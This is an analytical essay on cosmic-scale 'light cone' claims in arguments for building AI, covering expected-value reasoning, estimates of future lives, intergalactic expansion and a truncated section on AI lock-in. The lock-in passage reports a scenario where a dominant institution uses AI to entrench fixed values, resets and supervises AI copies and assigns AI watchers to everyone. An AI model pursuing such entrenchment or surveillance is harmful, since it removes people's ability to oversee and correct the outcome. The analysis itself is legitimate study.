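# Long-run value and cosmic-scale claims in arguments for AI development

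## What the claims say

Some arguments about artificial intelligence hold that whoever builds the technology, or fails to control it, could determine what happens across much of the universe for billions of years. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, once said that if the company succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" (quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025). AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people.

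"Light cone" is a term from the theory of relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event here and now can affect a distant place only after light from here has had time to arrive. On a diagram with space drawn across the page and time up it, the region within reach widens upwards from the present moment like a cone. The star Proxima Centauri is about 4.2 light-years away, so an action today could affect what happens there in five years but not next year. An event at distance d and time t from now lies inside the cone if d ≤ ct, where c is the speed of light. This formula leaves out the expansion of the universe, which puts many galaxies permanently out of reach. Altman's phrase therefore covers every good thing that anyone's actions could still affect, however far in the future.

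### Four claims

Cosmic-scale arguments about AI development tend to combine at least four separate claims. The size claim is that the future could hold vastly more value than the present. The influence claim is that AI could decide how that future goes. The capture claim is that one actor could gain lasting ownership or control of most of it. The duty claim is that people should therefore act in a certain way, for instance by building AI quickly, slowly, or before somebody else does.

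People run these claims together because they sound like steps of a single argument, but each could be true without the others. The future could be vast but depend little on AI, if war or biotechnology turned out to matter more. AI could settle the course of history without producing a winner, as it would if a system killed everyone. And a company could capture most of the economy on Earth even if nobody ever left the solar system.

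The claim about duty differs most from the others because it needs a moral premise as well as facts. Altman, for example, raised the possibility that OpenAI might capture the light cone and said that this "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". That is a view about who should own the proceeds, not a reason to build AGI. Someone could accept it and still conclude that nobody should build AGI.

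### Four meanings of "value"

The word "value" is also ambiguous. It can mean a firm's profit, which is what it keeps after paying its costs. It can mean economic output, the market worth of everything an economy produces, regardless of who receives the money. It can mean control over resources, meaning the power to decide what happens to land, energy, computers or, in this literature, galaxies. It can also mean moral value, which is how good things are for people and for any other beings whose lives count.

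Whether the AI business of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, gained value in 2025 depends on what value means. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and then had to publish the accounts. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for SpaceX's sale of shares to the public, reports that the AI segment had an operating loss of $6,355 million on revenue of $3,201 million in 2025, so it clearly didn't gain value in the sense of profit. It clearly did in the sense of control over resources, since it put $12,727 million into capital expenditure that year and SpaceX believes that its clusters of AI training computers are now the largest on Earth. The accounts don't show whether any of this made the world better.

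Profit and moral value can also conflict. In City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, complained that SpaceX may squander its money on sending people to Mars instead of paying its shareholders, even if Starlink, its satellite internet service, earns tens of billions of dollars a year. Someone who believes in settling Mars would consider that spending the company's main purpose.

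A firm can capture revenue or territory, but it is hard to say what "capturing" moral value would mean. If a distant galaxy came to hold a trillion happy lives, the goodness would lie in those lives, whoever owned the galaxy, though an owner could decide whether such lives came about. OpenAI blurred this distinction when it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. *Not for Private Gain* quotes the announcement, in which the company wanted most of the "value (monetary or otherwise)" it created to benefit everyone. A limit on investors' returns can redirect the monetary value, but the rest depends on who controls the technology and what they do with it. Altman's remark is therefore most defensible as a claim about control over resources, and it would take a separate argument to show that this control leads to anything morally good or bad.

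### From size to duty

Arguments that treat a large future as a reason for action usually rely on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coastguard station has one boat and two distress calls. Going north will certainly save 10 people. Going south has a 5% chance of saving 400 and a 95% chance of saving nobody. The expected value is 10 lives for going north and 0.05 × 400 = 20 lives for going south. A coastguard who maximises expected value therefore goes south, even though the trip will most likely save no one.

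Arguments about the far future apply this arithmetic to acts that shift the odds. Say that the long-run future will go either well, with value V, or badly, with value zero, and that some act raises the probability of the good outcome from p to p + Δp. Expected value then rises from pV to (p + Δp)V. Subtract one from the other and the formula is:

gain from an act = change in the probability of a good long-run outcome × value of that outcome

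or Δp × V for short. To see its force, invent a future of 10¹⁵ lives (a million billion) and an act that improves the odds of reaching it by one in a billion. The product is a million lives. Hardly anything a person could do for people alive today would compete with that, and this is the whole trick, or the whole insight, depending on whom one asks.

Each of the four claims contributes to the formula. Size makes V enormous. Influence makes Δp more than negligible for decisions about AI. Capture affects both terms, because an actor about to control most of the future would have unusual power over the odds, and that actor's wishes would largely determine V. Duty supplies the rule that one ought to choose the act with the largest product of Δp and V.

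The calculation sets the value of the bad outcome at zero for convenience. If the bad outcome instead has some value W, the gain becomes Δp × (V − W). W could be well below zero (a future full of suffering) or not far below V (a future that is only a bit disappointing). The calculation also assumes that Δp is positive, but it can be negative. In the invented example, the same multiplication gives a loss of a million lives for an act that lowers the odds of a good future by one in a billion. A huge V is therefore no reason to favour any AI policy until someone has shown which way the policy moves the odds.

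Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have done much to popularise it. The usual argument is roughly that people who will live later matter no less for living later, that there could be a great many of them, and that what people do now can make their lives better or worse. Strong longtermism goes further and treats the far future as the most important feature of our most important decisions. The weaker view doesn't depend on multiplying tiny probabilities by giant numbers, since someone can hold it simply because leaving a ruined world to their descendants seems wrong. It also doesn't make AI a priority by itself. For that, a longtermist must also accept the influence claim, and one who does might well want AI development to slow down.

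An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would count, but a disaster that killed most people would not if civilisation eventually recovered. Longtermists write so much about these risks because an existential catastrophe permanently rules out the good outcome, which makes preventing one the most direct way to raise p. But people can worry about extinction without holding any view about distant galaxies, because extinction in the near future would also kill some eight billion people who are alive now. Altman and senior OpenAI employees signed a public statement, quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and someone could sign it out of concern only for people alive today.

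### Who makes these claims now

Musk makes the most sweeping claims, in a memo announcing the purchase of xAI. Scientific American reported that the memo carried his signature and appeared on SpaceX's website. According to Fortune (2026), it describes the joint mission as growing until the company can build a "sentient sun", with the aim of understanding the universe and spreading consciousness beyond the solar system. Musk's practical proposal is to put data centres in orbit, on satellites that run AI chips on solar power. In the excerpt reproduced in Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026), he calculates that launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity annually, and he sees a path to launching one terawatt a year from Earth. He says the proceeds and the technology would then make possible bases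 on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and "ultimately expansion to the Universe".

The multiplication is right, but the satellites would fall far short of the cosmic-scale goal. According to Telecompetitor, Musk called a constellation of a million satellites a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that harnesses the full power of its star (the scale is named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev). The Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If one terawatt were added each year, reaching that figure would take some 400 trillion years, so the plan depends almost entirely on later growth far beyond anything that rockets can launch from Earth.

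In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX repeats its mission and adds the argument that life on a single planet "exposes humanity to existential threats". The company does not want people to go extinct as the dinosaurs did. It says that AI "accelerates" the mission and that AI's arrival "intensifies the urgency". SpaceX makes a size claim, without giving a number, when it looks forward to a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization". The influence claim is weaker than it first sounds, because SpaceX says only that AI speeds up the settlement of space and improves life on Earth, not that AI decides whether the long-run future goes well.

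SpaceX describes capture in commercial terms. It wants to create "trillion-dollar" markets, and it expects control of the physical inputs (chips, data centres and electricity) to determine the future of AI. It does not claim that it will own the future. However, Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale on the terms in the prospectus, so he would direct whatever SpaceX won. SpaceX makes the duty claim plainly in the prospectus, where it offers the cosmic mission as a reason to build AI, to build it fast and to buy the shares. The argument from existential threats is the weakest part of its case. A self-sustaining city on Mars would be good insurance against an asteroid but much poorer insurance against a hostile AI, which could presumably get to Mars as well.

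Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also talks about the galaxy, but with more conditions. According to NDTV's report, he told WIRED in 2025 that "if everything goes well", AGI could cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, and "if that all happens", an era should follow "where we travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy", which he thought would "begin to happen in 2030". *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) carried a headline saying he predicted that people would colonise the galaxy in 2030, which left out both the "if" and the "begin". In February 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a podcast interview in which he put the new golden era 10 or 15 years away and said exploring the galaxy would come eventually. Either his date slipped by several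 years in eight months or he was talking about different stages of the same process, and in both cases 2030 is not a reliable forecast.

Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reported that Hassabis, in an essay published in July 2026, put the impact of AGI at perhaps "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". This is close to the strongest form of the influence claim, and he concluded from it that there is a duty to be cautious. According to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe* (2026), he is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but only if they allow themselves enough time, which neither the industry nor society is doing in the current commercial and geopolitical race. He proposed an American standards body, to which laboratories would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before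 release.

None of these statements includes a capture claim. They do present the benefits of AGI as a reason to build it, and expansion into space is one of those benefits, but their arguments depend very little on it. Without it, Hassabis would still have cures for diseases and clean energy, which would be reason enough for most people, and Musk's memo would still have a business plan for cheaper computing.

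Altman's case is harder to classify because his best-known claims come from different years and serve different purposes. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". On its own, this claim about feasibility is none of the four, though it makes all of them more pressing. *Not for Private Gain* also quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that makes the influence claim, saying that AGI could "elevate humanity" by increasing abundance and could also bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The capture claim comes from Altman's light-cone remark, which he made years before *Reflections* as a warning about investors.

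Altman gave an earlier reason for building AI in an email of May 2015, several months before OpenAI existed. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". This argument claims a duty to build AI before rivals do, and it doesn't depend on how large the future will be.

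## How large the reachable future could be

The size claim rests on a multiplication. To work out how many lives the future could hold, one estimates how many stars people or their machines could reach, how many minds the energy of one star could support, and how long it could go on supporting them:

lives = stars × minds per star × duration ÷ length of one life

Published estimates of how many lives the future could hold range from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵⁸, a difference of 42 orders of magnitude. Both figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used different assumptions at different times.

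### Bostrom's calculation of 2003

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, and put it at 10¹³ stars. He began with simulated minds, meaning human minds that run as programs on a computer. The futurist Robert Bradbury had estimated that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Bostrom put the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and thought that simulating the mind's surroundings would add little to that. The rest is arithmetic:

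- minds per star: 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵
- minds in the supercluster at any one time: 10²⁵ × 10¹³ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts a century, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so this is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He then repeated the calculation for biological people, assuming that 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star. That gives 10²³ people at any one time, or over 10¹³ lives per second. The two results differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ entirely because the first calculation assumed 10²⁵ programs per star and the second assumed 10¹⁰ people.

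Both results are rates, because Bostrom wanted to know how much is lost while the stars' energy goes unused. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Calculating a total also requires a duration. If the stars last another five billion years, or 50 million centuries, the supercluster could support about 5 × 10⁴⁵ simulated lives or 5 × 10³⁰ biological ones over that time.

### How expansion limits what anyone can reach

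The Virgo Supercluster is a tiny part of what is physically within reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated the outer limit using the standard model of cosmology, in which space expands between galaxies that gravity does not hold together. A constant "dark energy" speeds up this expansion until distances double about every 12 billion years.

Imagine a map of the galaxies as they stand today, and a light signal that leaves Earth now. In its first year the signal crosses one light-year of the map. Once distances have doubled, a year of travel covers only half a light-year of the map, and once they have quadrupled, a quarter. If a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t relative to today, the total distance that the signal ever covers on the map is

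R = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future

Measured in today's distances, a light signal covers less ground each year as space expands, and the yearly amounts shrink so fast that their total, R, is finite even if the signal travels forever. If distances in the universe doubled exactly every 12 billion years, R would be 12 ÷ ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light-years. Ord used the measured expansion rate and got 16.5 billion, so a signal that leaves today will never reach a galaxy that is now 17 billion light-years away.

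Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable in principle, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year each year, which puts roughly three more galaxies out of reach.

Three galaxies a year pass out of reach, which is only about one part in five billion of the reachable volume. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours) would remain within reach.

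Speed matters much more than starting date. A spacecraft that maintains a fraction f of the speed of light gets f times as far as light does, so it can reach f³ times the volume. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth of the galaxies that light can.

These limits depend on dark energy staying constant. If it faded enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. If it grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. When Ord wrote, measurements put the key parameter within about 10% of the value for constant dark energy but did not rule out the alternatives.

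### From starlight to lives

How much computation the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts could power depends on the hardware, but physics sets a limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun could power roughly 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. Bradbury's figure of 10⁴² operations per second is about 100,000 times lower, so it does not require perfectly efficient hardware.

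Bostrom later extended his count to the whole reachable universe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives one set of totals, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives another. An entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, lists the larger set as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, and about 10³⁵ biological people or about 10⁵⁸ digital ones. The table converts all population totals into 100-year lives.

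| Bostrom's estimate | Lives | What drives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, biological, Virgo Supercluster | 10²³ per century | 10¹³ stars with 10¹⁰ people each |
| 2003, simulated, Virgo Supercluster | 10³⁸ per century | 10²⁵ minds per star in place of 10¹⁰ people |
| 2013, biological, Earth only | 10¹⁶ in total | a billion people for a billion years |
| 2013, biological, reachable universe | 10³² in total | some 10¹⁶ habitable planets in place of one |
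| 2013, simulated, reachable universe | 10⁵² in total | computers around every star in place of people around one star in 1,000 |
| 2014, biological, reachable universe | 10³⁵ in total | one star in 10 habitable in place of one in 1,000, and about 10 times as many stars |
| 2014, simulated, reachable universe | 10⁵⁸ in total | computers some 100,000 times as powerful |

Bostrom's 2014 estimate, in the last row, leaves almost none of the wide margin for imperfect engineering in his 2003 estimate. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, the 10⁵⁸ lives correspond to 10⁸⁵ computer operations. Spread over 10²⁰ stars that each shine for 10¹⁸ seconds (about 30 billion years), that is 10⁴⁷ operations per second per star, right at the room-temperature limit.

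The 2013 article also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Bostrom equates 10⁵⁴ simulated life-years with 10⁷¹ operations, but at 10¹⁷ operations per second the product is about 3 × 10⁷⁸. The published figure is the result of not multiplying by the roughly 30 million seconds in a year. The count of lives doesn't depend on the number of operations.

The computing power of a brain is also uncertain. The usual estimate, as given in Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cosmic endowment*, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses (connections) per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. But according to the entry, it is doubtful that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse. If the true figure were a million times higher, each total for simulated minds would be a million times smaller.

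The totals don't account for whether stars would last long enough to be reached. In 2013 Bostrom assumed that stars last five billion years on average and that no new ones form. Light travels at most five billion light-years in that time, and a sphere of that radius holds under 3% of the affectable universe. Taken literally, the assumption means that most of the stars in the estimate would burn out before anybody reached them. Ord offers a partial answer. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and starlight carries off less than 0.1% of a star's mass. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives up 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that could exploit this would lose little if the stars had already burnt out. This rescues the estimate, but it depends on a technology more speculative than solar panels.

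A civilisation could do much more computation by waiting to use its energy, because the universe is cooling and erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation as now. Bostrom cites a theoretical ceiling of 10¹²¹ operations for a civilisation that saved all its energy until the universe stopped cooling. Ord treats such figures as upper bounds, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at those temperatures. Waiting would not make the future infinite, however. Krauss and Starkman (2000) concluded in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe.

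### Whether anyone could get there

All the larger totals require travel between galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that this would take surprisingly few resources for a civilisation that already used most of the Sun's output. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task a person can perform.

One plan for building a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star, starts on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet, turn the rock and metal into mirrors, and put the mirrors into orbit around the Sun, where they collect power for more mining. Each cycle takes five years. Growth is exponential, so the machines finish dismantling Mercury in about 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four.

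The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed a replicator mass of 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can build an oak. The probe also needs a rocket and fuel to stop. On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, builds more machines and launches probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

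| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Total energy (joules) | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Time at the swarm's full output | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with a 500-ton replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

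The six hours in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" refer to the fusion case. Even the 500-ton replicator, which they took from a cautious 1980 design, would need only about 11,000 years of the swarm's power. That is short on a cosmic timescale, so energy is unlikely to be the obstacle.

The probes look less plausible. At these speeds a speck of dust would hit with the force of a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a coasting probe would have a frontal cross-section of only one square centimetre. They calculated that about 31 antimatter probes would have to set out for one to arrive, and rounded this up to 40. But this number grows exponentially with the cross-section, so doubling the cross-section would raise it from 31 to about 940. They seem to use the same cross-section for the heavier probes, and a 35-ton probe that narrow would be a rod some 18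 kilometres long, even if it were as dense as uranium. They point out that shielding might solve this, but they didn't design any.

They admit other weak points. Dust inside the Milky Way may make it impossible to launch directly from the Sun, so the probes might need staging posts outside the galaxy. A small loss of efficiency in the fission rocket would sharply reduce its ability to stop. They also concede that it is much easier to show that physics allows a machine than to say when, or whether, anyone could build it. The machine would also have to work after a very long wait, since Ord notes that even trips between neighbouring groups of galaxies would take millions of years. He thinks such trips would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans, so the totals for biological people in other galaxies also depend on machines that could grow or build people on arrival.

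Armstrong and Sandberg make a good case that no known law of physics forbids intergalactic settlement. They haven't shown that it is likely, and nobody has yet built a machine that could copy itself from raw asteroid rock.

### Whether others are there already

The totals also depend on no other civilisation settling the stars first. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this becomes less certain as the region counted gets larger.

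Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is mainly about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign that other civilisations have reached Earth. They ran their calculation backwards to count the galaxies from which a civilisation could have arrived by now. The count is 2.6 million if civilisations set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. The easier intergalactic travel is, the harder it is to explain why none seem to have come, which is a problem for large estimates of the reachable future. Such an estimate could still stand if civilisations are extremely rare, but most of it would disappear if settlement is much harder than it looks on paper.

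Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) for the rarity of intelligent life. Earlier writers had multiplied single best guesses for the chance of life, of intelligence and so on, and concluded that there were many other civilisations. The three replaced each guess with the full range of values that current science allows, and found a substantial chance that humanity is alone. Suppose, for example, that someone thinks the reachable universe is equally likely to contain 200 other civilisations or none. The average is 100, but there is still a 50% chance that there are none.

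Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson reached a less optimistic view in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). If advanced life needs several unlikely steps, as they assume, most of it should appear late in the history of the universe, but humans have appeared early. They explain this with "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and occupy the space where latecomers would have evolved, so any species like ours has to appear before that space is taken. If they are right, humanity's expansion would stop at another civilisation's border long before it reached the cosmological limit.

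The absence of visible alien civilisations is only weak evidence against this. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would be invisible from Earth until it had covered half the distance here, and one expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as it became visible.

If the nearest borders with rival civilisations lay a tenth of the way to the limit, humanity would get a thousandth of the volume, which would take only three zeros off the estimate. Rivals also affect how much would be lost if humanity died out. For galaxies that others would then settle, the loss would be only the difference in value between what humans would have done with them and what the others would do.

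### How much depends on digital minds

Bostrom's totals for simulated minds depend on functionalism, or something close to it, being true. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together, so a sufficiently exact simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious too. Others think that consciousness depends on the biology itself, so a program that copied everything a brain does would still feel nothing. There is no accepted test that would settle the question.

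The next table shows how much of the possible future remains without digital minds or without travel to other galaxies. It uses the 2014 assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg's count of 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way, and a remaining lifetime of five billion years for the Sun.

| Where people or machines settle | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable universe (10²⁰ stars) | 10³⁵ | 10⁵⁸ |
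| Milky Way only | 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁹ |
| Earth only, or computers around the Sun | 10¹⁶ | 10³⁷ |

Excluding digital minds lowers the estimates in the top two rows by 23 orders of magnitude, compared with nine for excluding every other galaxy. On these assumptions, computers around the Sun alone could hold about 100 times as many lives as biological people could live in the entire reachable universe. With the weaker computers of 2003, they would hold about 1/200 as many. The largest estimates therefore depend more on the philosophy of mind than on cosmology.

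In an expected-value calculation, doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious scales down their contribution but does not eliminate it. If there is a 1% chance that simulated minds are conscious, the expected total falls from 10⁵⁸ to 10⁵⁶. To bring it down to the biological figure, one would have to put the chance at about 1 in 10²³, and few people are that certain about any philosophical question. Bostrom uses the same reasoning when he gives his 2013 estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and still gets an overwhelming result.

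The smallest figure avoids most of these disputes because it doesn't depend on space travel or a theory of consciousness. If a billion people were alive on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be more than a million future lives for every person alive today. This assumes that civilisation lasts that long.

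## How AI could fix the course of the long-run future

Even a future of that size gives people a reason to act now only if their acts still make a difference much later, and most acts don't. When a town repairs a road, the repair lasts perhaps 20 years before the road needs work again. The influence claim is therefore mostly a claim about how long effects last. Unlike road repairs, AI would matter to the far future if it could make some present choices permanent, or nearly so.

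### How long an effect lasts

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, treats an effect as lasting until a later event cancels it. If an effort saves humanity from extinction, a second catastrophe could cancel that effect by killing everyone. The appearance of another civilisation would also cancel it, because from then on there would be intelligent life in the reachable universe whether or not humans had survived. Likewise, if campaigners win a right that parliament would have granted 30 years later anyway, they have made 30 years' difference, even if the right lasts forever.

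Suppose that a cancelling event has the same probability r of happening in any year, and call the average duration of the effect D. The effect lasts one year, and then with probability 1 − r it is back where it started, with another D years to go on average. So

D = 1 + (1 − r)D, which gives D = 1/r

If an effect has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the yearly chance is one in a billion, it lasts a billion years on average and has a 99.999% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

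If the same amount of value were at stake every year, the longer-lasting effect would be worth a million times as much. The gap is wider if civilisation spreads through space, because the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. Tarsney's formula allows for this:

expected gain = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the Δp of the basic expected-value formula, and the integral is its V, reduced to allow for cancellation. In the integral, v(t) is the value per year that depends on being in the good state at time t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect by then. When v(t) grows as t³, the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴, so an effect that lasts 10 times as long is worth 10,000 times as much.

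Tarsney applied the formula to a choice between spending $1 million on public health and spending it on reducing existential risk, and deliberately picked figures unfavourable to longtermism. Public health programmes could save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. For existential risk, he assumed that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. That effort would take 10¹⁶ hours of work, of which $1 million buys 20,000, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He counted only benefits that come after the thousand years. From then on, he assumed, Earth would produce six billion years of healthy life annually, and settlers would spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star.

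The table gives the expected benefit of reducing existential risk as a multiple of the benefit of public health.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Average duration (1/rate) | With space settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
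| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 |

With space settlement, reducing existential risk does more good if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, the events have to be rarer than about once every 83 million years. This Earth-only figure is lower than the 1/rate rule implies because Tarsney assumed that Earth becomes uninhabitable after 500 million years. But the Earth-only result depends heavily on his pessimistic estimate of p, the reduction in risk that $1 million buys. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction and the solar system came to hold 100 times as much value as today, reducing existential risk would do more good even with a cancelling event about every 170 years.

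Nobody knows the true rate. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below one in a hundred per year, and sees no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as 10⁻²⁰. This uncertainty strengthens the longtermist case, because the cases in which effects last longest contribute most to the average. If space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and the rate would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one in a million per year, those cases alone contribute 47 million ÷ 1 million, or 47 times the benefit of public health.

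Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if one is willing to maximise expected value even when nearly all of it comes from very improbable outcomes. Whether one should do so is a separate dispute. He suspects that people should plan for thousands or millions of years, not billions or trillions. He expects the effects of reforming institutions or changing values to be cancelled at a higher rate than those of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or make it themselves if nobody has yet. AI could remove that difference if it made values and institutions about as hard to reverse as extinction.

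### The argument for lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could fix the course of the long-run future in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Human extinction would count, as would a world in which everyone with power held one of a few sets of values and was very unlikely ever to adopt another. They argue that lock-in would be feasible with AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but they do not argue that it is likely.

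The argument starts with AI's potential to store its founders' views in detail. The writers of the Bible recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out what they would have said about a technology they never imagined. A stored AI system that had spent years learning its founders' views could answer such questions, as could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one. Either could hold a goal as complicated as preserving democracy, along with detailed judgements about what that goal requires in difficult cases.

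Digital storage also makes error correction possible. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them agree on. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of damage, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong less than once in a billion times. A fire or a meteor could damage every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many different places.

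An institution also needs someone to carry out its goals, and people age, die and want things for themselves. An institution with AGI could give every essential job to AI systems, which don't age and could be replaced from stored copies. These systems would have to be aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to ensure this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The systems would not need to be smarter than people. An institution that already dominated the world could test them for as long as it liked, because it could stop others from deploying AI less carefully. Its founders might also accept a system that shared most of their values, since generations of human successors might share fewer.

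Even a well-aligned system might change as it learned, particularly if its goals, like those of humans, were mixed up with everything else it knew. Under the proposed remedy, the institution would handle hard cases by starting several fresh copies of its first system, briefing each differently and comparing their verdicts. It would often reset its working systems to a thoroughly tested state and use copies that had learned little to supervise copies that had learned a lot. It could also shield the systems from any argument that reliably changed their minds and, in the extreme, stop philosophy and new technology altogether.

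The last step is protection from outside threats. Ord estimates that the existential risk from natural causes is about 1 in 10,000 per century. AI systems would be hardier than people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by blocking out the sun for years, and machines could run on nuclear power during that time. They could survive the death of the Sun by moving to a few nearby stars.

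Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution whose military and economic power is already uncontested by human rivals. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into unoccupied space. If necessary, it could assign an AI watcher to every person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy, so individual surveillance would depend on computing becoming much cheaper, as they expect it to.

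They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid and the one about AI systems' goals less certain. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid most causes of change by stagnating. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

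### Why this century might matter

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill replies to people who accept that extinction has permanent effects but expect the effects of everything else to fade. He first argues that extinction may be less final than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. That leaves less than a 25% chance that it would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would be only about a quarter as valuable as it seems.

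His second answer is that several technologies could make other outcomes last about as long as extinction. Four of them would give people more control over the future:

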